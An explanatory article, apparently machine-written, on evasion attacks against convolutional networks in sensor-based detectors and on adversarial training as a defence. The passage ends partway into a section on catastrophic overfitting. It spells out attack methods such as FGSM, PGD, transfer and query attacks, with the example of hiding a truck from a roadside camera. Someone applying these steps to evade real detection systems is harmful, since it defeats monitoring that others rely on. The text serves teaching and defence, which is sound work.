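# Adversarial training of convolutional networks against evasion attacks in sensor-based detection systems

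## How an evasion attack works on a network that reads sensor images

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes a grid of numbers, most often the pixels of an image, and computes what the image contains. Engineers use these networks to interpret data from cameras, thermal imagers, radars and other sensors, since software can also turn a radar return or a heat map into an image. The networks are accurate on ordinary data, but researchers first demonstrated in 2013 that a person who knows how a network computes its answer can work out a small change to the input that makes the answer wrong, often while the network's reported confidence stays high.

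An evasion attack changes the input to an already trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples that they recompute throughout training. How well this protects the network depends on what the attacker can access and change, and on how well the attacker computes the change.

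### From the scene to the stored detection

An unattended sensor collects and classifies data without anyone checking each observation. One example is a camera beside a remote track that records passing vehicles. Light passes through the lens onto a chip, and the electronics turn the light at each point into whole numbers, commonly from 0 to 255 for each of three colours. Software then corrects the colours, often compresses the file, shrinks the picture to the network's fixed input size and divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The network turns these numbers into scores. Finally, code compares the scores with a threshold and writes a line to storage, such as "truck, 14:02, confidence 0.93". If the device then deletes the picture to save space, later users have only that line.

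An attacker can intervene at any of these stages. They can paint a pattern on the truck or put something in front of the lens. With access to the device or its data link, they can edit the pixel values after the chip has produced them. They can also leave the input alone and tamper with the training data months earlier, with the network's parameters in the device's memory, or with the stored line. Evasion covers only the changes to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, excludes flipped bits in a network's parameters and errors in the processing pipeline from the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

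The same guide points out that most of this research assumes, often without stating it, that the attacker can edit the model's input values directly. For the camera on the track, this assumes a generous level of access. Someone who can rewrite pixels inside the device could often rewrite the stored detection too, and would not need an adversarial example. An attacker outside the device does need one, and has to make a change that still works after passing through the lens and the preprocessing.

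Some adversarial changes survive capture by a sensor. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), researchers computed adversarial images for Inception, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and fed them to the network through a phone camera. Many still caused errors, although the method used to compute them did not account for the camera. Attacks designed for the physical scene, which use printed patterns or interfere with the optics, start from the same calculation as digital attacks.

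### What the network computes

The network's basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights, for example three by three. Software lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds the nine products, then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats. Suppose the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel to zero. If the left and middle columns of the patch are dark (0.1) and the right column is bright (0.9), the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4, so high values in the output mark vertical edges. Training sets the weights, and they are the same at every position, so the edge of a truck gives the same response anywhere in the image.

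A network stacks many filters in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Between the layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked a typical small network. It takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, with pooling over two-by-two blocks in between. After these come a layer of 64 units and an output layer with ten values, one for each class. Softmax turns those ten scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities.

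The loss is a number used in training to measure how wrong an output is. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each of which is the rate at which the loss rises when one quantity increases slightly. During training, the software computes the slopes for the weights by backpropagation and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute a slope for every pixel. An attacker uses these slopes to shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, without changing the weights.

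All of this describes a classifier, which gives one label to the whole image. The camera on the track more likely runs an object detector, which finds objects in the image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence. Typical detectors score many candidate boxes, drop those with confidence below a threshold and merge those that overlap on the same object. The loss covers each box's position as well as its class, so an attacker can aim for more kinds of error. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering one confidence from 0.6 to 0.4 can be enough to remove a truck from the record. Other changes can relabel the truck, misplace its box or add a vehicle that was never there. Researchers developed the basic attacks on classifiers, and the same attacks work on detectors once the detector's loss replaces the classifier's.

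### Evasion, threat models and budgets

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, separates attacks by when they happen. Evasion manipulates the data given to a finished classifier, while poisoning manipulates its training data, so that the classifier is already faulty when training ends. The two require different defenses, because careful control over the training set does not protect against a pattern painted on a truck after training.

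Anyone who claims that a network withstands evasion must specify which attacks it withstands. They do this with a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, so *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), a study of networks on small devices, ranks a defence against them above one that stops only targeted attacks. In practice, a few errors matter more than the rest. A smuggler on the track gains if the record omits the truck, but gains little from making the camera mistake a fox for a dog.

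What the attacker can change is usually a matter of size. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. The rule is that the distance between them may not exceed a perturbation budget ε. Most work on images measures the distance by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change made to any single pixel or input value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over all i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image simultaneously by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ₁ norm instead adds up the absolute changes over all pixels, and the ℓ₂ norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. If an attacker uses the full ε on each of 10,000 inputs, the ℓ∞ distance is ε, the ℓ₂ distance is 100ε and the ℓ₁ distance is 10,000ε, so a budget is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

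The reason for keeping ε small is that the true answer should stay the same. A picture of a truck with every pixel off by a few steps is still a picture of a truck, and any other label is an error. Given a budget, one can define how bad things may get. For a network with weights θ, an image x with correct label y, and loss L, the attacker's problem is to find

max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

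and the average of this maximum over many images is one measure of robustness. A more common one is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Its counterpart is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly.

Carlini and colleagues concede that small perturbation budgets represent real threats in only a highly limited way. A sticker, for example, changes a small area by a large amount and so exceeds any small ℓ∞ budget. They defend using these budgets because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although robustness to the former does not imply robustness to the latter. This reasoning is plausible for an attacker who can alter the image freely. It is less obvious for one whose changes must reach the sensor through a lens from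 forty metres away, since that attacker may be unable to produce the fine pixel pattern on which the digital attack relies.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume a white-box attacker, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. *SoK* (2024), a later review, argues that earlier threat models describe the attacker's information too loosely. According to the review, this mattered little when most papers studied attackers who knew everything, but it matters more now that many study attackers with partial knowledge. The term "black-box" alone doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the model, how often, or whether the model returns a label or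 a full set of probabilities.

### The first demonstrations

Attackers had been evading spam filters for years before anyone tried evasion on deep networks, and earlier research covered mainly linear filters, which add up weighted evidence for and against a message being spam. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a method that works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and changes it in steps, following the gradient to lower its "malicious" score. If a step takes the sample too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. They also argued that an attacker should go well past the decision boundary, because a sample that barely crosses it will be caught if the defender tightens the threshold slightly.

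The demonstration on images used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier told threes from sevens, and the attack made it label a "3" as a "7" by changing the pixels by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about six per pixel. The larger experiment was on PDF files carrying malware. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier.

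Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the network's score being nearly flat far from the boundary, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. They added a term to the attack that drew the sample towards typical harmless files, and the attack made progress again. The flat score had made the search harder without making the networks safer. The same problem recurs in later tests of defences, where it is called gradient masking.

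In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep networks and introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser to approximate the smallest change r to an image x, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r while all pixels stay in the valid range. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, correctly recognised a series of photographs but labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see.

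On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger, caused that network no errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. So an engineer who tests a sensor by adding random noise to its images learns almost nothing about how well it resists an attacker.

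### The fast gradient sign method

Why should a tiny change matter so much when a large random one does not? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest model there is. A linear model computes a score for, say, "truck" by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If the attacker adds a change η to the input, the score changes by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ and by nothing else. The budget allows each ηᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. Each term of the sum can be treated separately, and each becomes as large as possible when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight. The best change for raising the score is therefore

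η = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if m is the average size of a weight. To lower the score, the attacker flips all the signs.

For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, n = 10,000. If each weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, about 0.031, the attack moves the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 10,000, or about 3.1. If every pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel. The resulting change in score has a standard deviation of 0.031 × 0.01 × √10,000, or about 0.03, which is a hundredth of the attack's effect. If a two-class model had given "truck" a probability of 88%, which corresponds to a score of 2, the attack would lower the score to about −1.1 and the probability to 24%. The random change would leave the probability within a percentage point or so of 88%.

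The ratio between the two effects is √n, so it grows with the number of inputs. Larger images are not always proportionally easier to attack, because the absolute shift also depends on the weights, which may well be smaller in a model with more inputs.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance one can approximate its loss by a straight slope. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of w, and the result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

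x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network once and runs backpropagation once, then moves each pixel up or down by the full ε, depending only on whether its slope is positive or negative. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet photographs, they changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large network, with an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. An 8-bit camera already discards differences finer than that, and a sensible classifier would have no reason to react to them.

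Researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its central assumption. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within small regions and bends at their borders, so one can count the borders between an image and its adversarial version. If the explanation held literally, both would lie in one region, but they did not, and the path that FGSM takes crossed more borders than paths in random directions. The attack can still work, since the slope at the starting point can be a good guide even when the surface bends. But because of the bends, one long step along that slope need not end at the worst point within the budget.

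### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many short steps and to measure the slope afresh after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack for both testing and training. One step reads

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

- xᵗ is the image after t steps. The attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original x.
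- ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) is the slope of the loss for every pixel, computed at the current image and for the correct label y.
- sign( ) keeps only the direction for each pixel, as in FGSM.
- α is the step size, smaller than ε.
- Π is the projection. It returns any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. For the ℓ∞ norm this means cutting each pixel off at xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Implementations also keep it between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

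Follow one pixel. Its original value is 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. The random start puts it at 0.52. The slope is positive, so the first step takes it to 0.53. The slope is still positive and the second step would take it to 0.54, but the projection sets it back to 0.53. By then the other pixels have moved as well, the slope at this pixel may have turned negative, and the third step takes it to 0.52. FGSM would have set the pixel to 0.53 at the outset and stopped. (The name speaks of descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative of the loss.)

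PGD may not reach the highest loss in the permitted region. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The evidence supports the conjecture for the networks they examined, though they accept that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst possible change, and careful evaluations combine several attacks, as the AutoAttack suite does.

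### Attacks without access to the network

FGSM and PGD require the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can train a substitute network on similar data, compute adversarial examples against it and use those on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different networks tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. In MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a network misclassified 6.6% of the examples made for a slightly smaller one, and the smaller network misclassified 20.3% of those made for the larger. Stronger random noise caused no errors on either network. The transfer rates were low partly because the alterations were as small as possible, just enough to fool the network they were made for. To improve transfer, attackers choose examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

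An attacker can train the substitute on little data. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 PDF files, which they labelled by querying the target classifier, and evaded the target almost as often as they did with full knowledge of it.

Query attacks send images directly to the target model and use its outputs to guide the attack. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one pixel slightly, see how the output changes and estimate that pixel's slope without knowing any weights. Raising and lowering each pixel separately takes 20,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for a 100-by-100 image. Methods such as NES need far fewer because they change all pixels at once in random patterns and average the results. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can use the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original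 while the label stays wrong. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds changes as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

An attacker cannot run a query-based attack on a roadside camera whose outputs they cannot see. But if the manufacturer sells the same camera model openly, the attacker can buy one and query it as often as they like, or extract the network's weights and use them to run PGD.

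### A small network under attack

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested these methods on a convolutional network without any defence. The network had two convolutional layers, one pooling layer, a layer of 128 units and ten outputs. They trained it at Minot State University with two passes through the 60,000 training images of MNIST, then attacked it on the 10,000 test images with full knowledge of its weights. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

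| ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.63% | 98.63% | none |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.3 |

At small budgets the two attacks are nearly equally effective, as expected when a linear approximation of the loss is accurate. They differ more in the middle of the range. At ε = 0.15, testing with FGSM alone would show almost twice the accuracy that the network keeps under PGD. At ε = 0.30, accuracy is close to zero under both attacks, and the network classifies only 41 of the 10,000 images correctly under PGD. The PGD test is slightly lenient at this budget, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel at most 0.20 from its starting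 value, which is less than the budget allows.

PGD's random starting point has little effect on the result. Over five random starts at ε = 0.15, accuracy under attack stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%, though it could vary more if the network were retrained. In one example, the network labelled an image of a seven "7" with a confidence of 0.9986, but labelled the FGSM version at ε = 0.15 "1" with a confidence of 0.71. A log of only labels and confidences would not show that the second label was wrong.

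Hummel and colleagues also tried rounding every pixel of the attacked images to one of 16 brightness levels before classification, which raised accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had computed the attack without it. An attacker who knew about the rounding could account for it, so the gain is weak evidence that rounding would help against a determined opponent.

None of these budgets carries over to colour photographs, partly because some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues use 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On the 0 to 255 scale, these are 76.5 and 8. Some networks also rescale their inputs. The CIFAR-10 images of Goodfellow and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so their ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation and cannot be read as a tenth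 of the brightness range.

MNIST digits tolerate larger changes than photographs because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. A shift of 0.25 of the brightness range leaves ink darker than paper, so people can still read the digit easily, and a classifier could in principle undo the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white. The task becomes impossible only beyond 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. In a photograph, a grey truck and the wet road behind it may differ by only a few hundredths of the brightness range, so a budget of 0.3 could erase the truck. A photograph also has more inputs over which to spread the change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000, compared with 784 for a digit.

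The MNIST network in the table loses about one percentage point of accuracy at ε = 0.02, which is 5 steps out of 255. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produces error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 steps. ImageNet is a much harder task, so some of those errors would occur on unaltered photographs too. Even so, a budget that barely affects accuracy on digits greatly reduces it on photographs, and raising the budget from 2 to 32 steps adds only a few points to the error rate of a one-step attack.

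## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training uses images as the sensor delivered them and does nothing to discourage weights that let a small change to an image cause an error. In each round of adversarial training, software instead makes small changes to the images to try to make the current network misclassify them, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed images correctly.

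Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into their training data, but each example took their optimiser a lot of computation to produce. Using the faster FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues took half of the training loss from clean MNIST digits and half from FGSM versions of them, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples.

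### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack and the training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem, as before, and E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The developer looks for the weights that minimize this average. The attacker chooses after the developer and knows the weights, so the formula describes a white-box attack. Problems of this form are much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald.

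If the inner maximum is low enough, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. For example, if the cross-entropy loss for a picture of a truck stays below 0.69 everywhere within the budget, the network gives "truck" a probability above one half for every permitted change. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss during training shows only that PGD did not find a higher one.

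### One training step

Training repeats the same few operations many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image, from a random starting point within the budget.
3. Pass the resulting adversarial images through the network, compute the loss for the original labels, and shift the weights in the direction that lowers it.
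4. Discard the adversarial images and draw the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 each for MNIST. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because each image gets a new random start in later passes.

The third operation treats the adversarial image as fixed, although different weights would have produced a different image. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. A small change to the worst-case image hardly changes the loss, just as a small step at the top of a hill hardly changes the height. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights, computed at that image, is therefore also the slope of the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLUs and pooling put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied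 on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

Adversarial training also requires a larger network. An ordinary classifier has to separate the points that represent images, while a robust one has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around those points, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training produced an accurate classifier with the same architecture. This is a problem for battery-powered sensors, whose designers choose small networks to save energy.

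### Fresh and stored examples

It would be cheaper to compute adversarial examples once, against a finished ordinary network, and to store them as extra training data. The transfer tests of Mądry and colleagues show why this protects less. They attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with images from three sources, using seven-step PGD and the same budget each time:

| Network on which they computed the attack | Accuracy of the robust network |
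|---|---|
| An ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| A separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| The robust network itself | 50.0% |

A stored set of adversarial images is difficult for the network early in training but soon teaches it little. As the network's weights change, its gradients change too and its weak points move, so an attacker who computes new images still succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tested their robust network on similar images, made against an ordinarily trained copy, and found them scarcely harder than clean ones, on which it scored 87.3%. This result shows how easy old examples become. They did not train a network on a stored set for this comparison, so the figures do not measure how robust such a network would be.

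Some developers take a middle course and retrain on a growing collection of adversarial examples. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, applied this to a detector of falsified messages inside a car. They added new adversarial examples to the training set in rounds and skipped those that the model already classified with high confidence. They report about 99% accuracy under four attacks. Their model is a recurrent network that reads 20 signals over time and separates two classes, so the result is weak evidence about a convolutional network that takes thousands of pixels as input.

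### A model with two features

For a linear model, one can solve the inner maximum exactly and see what adversarial training does to the weights. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1 and let the model decide by the sign of w·x + b. The margin is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the decision is right, and the loss falls as it grows. The best attack on a linear model, derived earlier, lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The margin that remains is

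y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Take an input with two features, x = (0.5, 0.1), whose correct label is +1, with b = 0 and ε = 0.2. Compare two sets of weights:

| Weights | Margin without attack | Loss of margin, ε‖w‖₁ | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 | −0.1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.55 |

Both models classify the clean input correctly and by a similar margin, but the attack defeats only the first. For both models, the attacker changes the input to (0.3, −0.1). The first feature shrinks but keeps its sign. The second feature was smaller than the attack budget, so the attacker can reverse its sign. In a model that puts most of its weight on the second feature, the reversed value is strong evidence for the wrong class.

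Training corrects this in small steps. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), each step adds a multiple of the input to the weights when the label is +1. If the weights start at (1, 4) and the learning rate is 1, an ordinary step on the clean input (0.5, 0.1) raises both weights, to about (1.14, 4.03). An adversarial step on the attacked input (0.3, −0.1) gives about (1.16, 3.95). The second weight falls because the second feature of the attacked input is evidence for the wrong label. If training continues on this one example, the second weight falls towards zero and stays near it. If it became negative, the attacker would raise the second feature to 0.3 instead, and the next step would push the weight up again.

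The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the ℓ₁ penalty that statisticians add to a loss to keep weights small, but it sits inside the loss. Once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, the loss is almost flat and the term has hardly any effect, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ₁ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

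### Robust and non-robust features

Do photographs contain anything like the second feature, a signal that really does predict the class and that a tiny change can reverse? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do, and that networks depend on such signals. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

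E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is a robust feature if the average stays positive after an attacker has done the worst to every image:

E[ min over permitted x′ of y · f(x′) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

Their main experiment began with the CIFAR-10 training photographs. For each photograph, they picked a target class, used a targeted attack to alter the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and stored the result under the target label. To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled throughout, with a picture that plainly shows a dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

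| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things, so the tiny changes to those pictures must have contained patterns that real cat pictures also contain. The bottom row is the better evidence, even though its scores are the lowest. If every dog in that training set were labelled "cat", a network that relied on visible shapes would call each dog in the test set a cat. With random targets, by contrast, a little correct information about shapes can leak into the training set, as Gabriel Goh showed in a response to the paper.

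In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph until both produced matching activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered images contained mainly the features that network uses. A new network trained on them without adversarial examples had good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, and would affect any accurate network trained on it in the ordinary way.

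On this account, adversarial training filters out fragile signals, as it did with the second weight in the linear model. This explains the drop in clean accuracy, since the network stops using signals that help on unaltered images. It may also explain why attacks transfer, since separate networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images made with one network, and the architectures that learned most from them were also the ones that adversarial examples from that network fooled most often.

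The account is incomplete, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Retraining with a different random start could remove such a blind spot, but it would leave a fragile signal in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the word "features", arguing that if these signals were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

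### TRADES and the price of robustness

Mądry's objective contains only attacked images, so it gives the developer no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary with a change of at most ε. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under PGD, so its boundary error was at least about 41.5%.

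An extreme example by Zhang and colleagues shows that the two parts can conflict. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between class −1 and class +1. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of the other class, so an attacker can always defeat it and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "+1" is wrong half of the time, but attacks can't change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. Stability alone is easy to achieve but useless, since a camera that records every object as a truck is also perfectly stable.

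Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part of the error. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign is the decision, it minimises the average of

φ( f(x)·y ) + max over permitted x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′) / λ )

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term is low when the network classifies the clean image correctly. The second is low when the scores of the clean and altered images have the same sign and are far from zero. A large λ shrinks the second term's influence and favours clean accuracy, and a small λ favours robustness. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier and a λ near zero to the constant one.

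With more than two classes, developers use the cross-entropy for the first term and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the second. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they are equal. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version that, for a single image, amounts to

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

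Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, and a few steps of PGD find an x′ that makes the divergence large. The coefficient β multiplies the robustness term, so a larger β means more robustness and usually less clean accuracy, whereas a larger λ has the opposite effect.

Suppose the network gives a clean picture of a truck a probability of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "car", and the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The network still labels both pictures correctly. The first term of the loss, which measures error on the clean picture, is 0.11. The second term, the divergence between the two predictions, is 0.31 before it is multiplied by β, so the total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6. With the larger coefficient, training adjusts the weights almost entirely to make the two predictions agree. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so if the network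 made the same wrong prediction for both pictures, the divergence would be zero and only the first term would correct the error.

### What the training costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs about eleven such pairs of passes, one per step to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and one to update the weights. The extra computation is needed only during training. The finished network is the same size as an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture and uses no more time or energy on the device.

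A backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together, but PGD training uses only one set at a time. Ali Shafahi and colleagues used both in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Their method trains on each batch m times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass provides the gradients to update the weights and to move the perturbation by one FGSM step. The next batch starts with the final perturbation from the previous batch. To keep the total amount of computation the same, the developer divides the number of passes through the data by m.

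More rounds (m) give stronger perturbations but less variety. With m = 2, a CIFAR-10 network had 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.92% accuracy under PGD. With m = 8 these were 85.96% and 46.82%, and with m = 10 both were slightly lower. Each run took about 800 minutes. Free adversarial training is still in use, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). It is faster than PGD training but slower than ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, notes that the method needed two days to train a robust ImageNet classifier, while ordinary training of a non-robust one can take hours.

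Wong and his co-authors went back to the simplest option, training on FGSM examples. This takes two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights. Mądry and colleagues had rejected this method because at large budgets their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD. They explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. Wong and his co-authors started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget and found that this could prevent the failure.

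### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, a network becomes more robust for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within one or a few epochs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual decline that also affects multi-step training.

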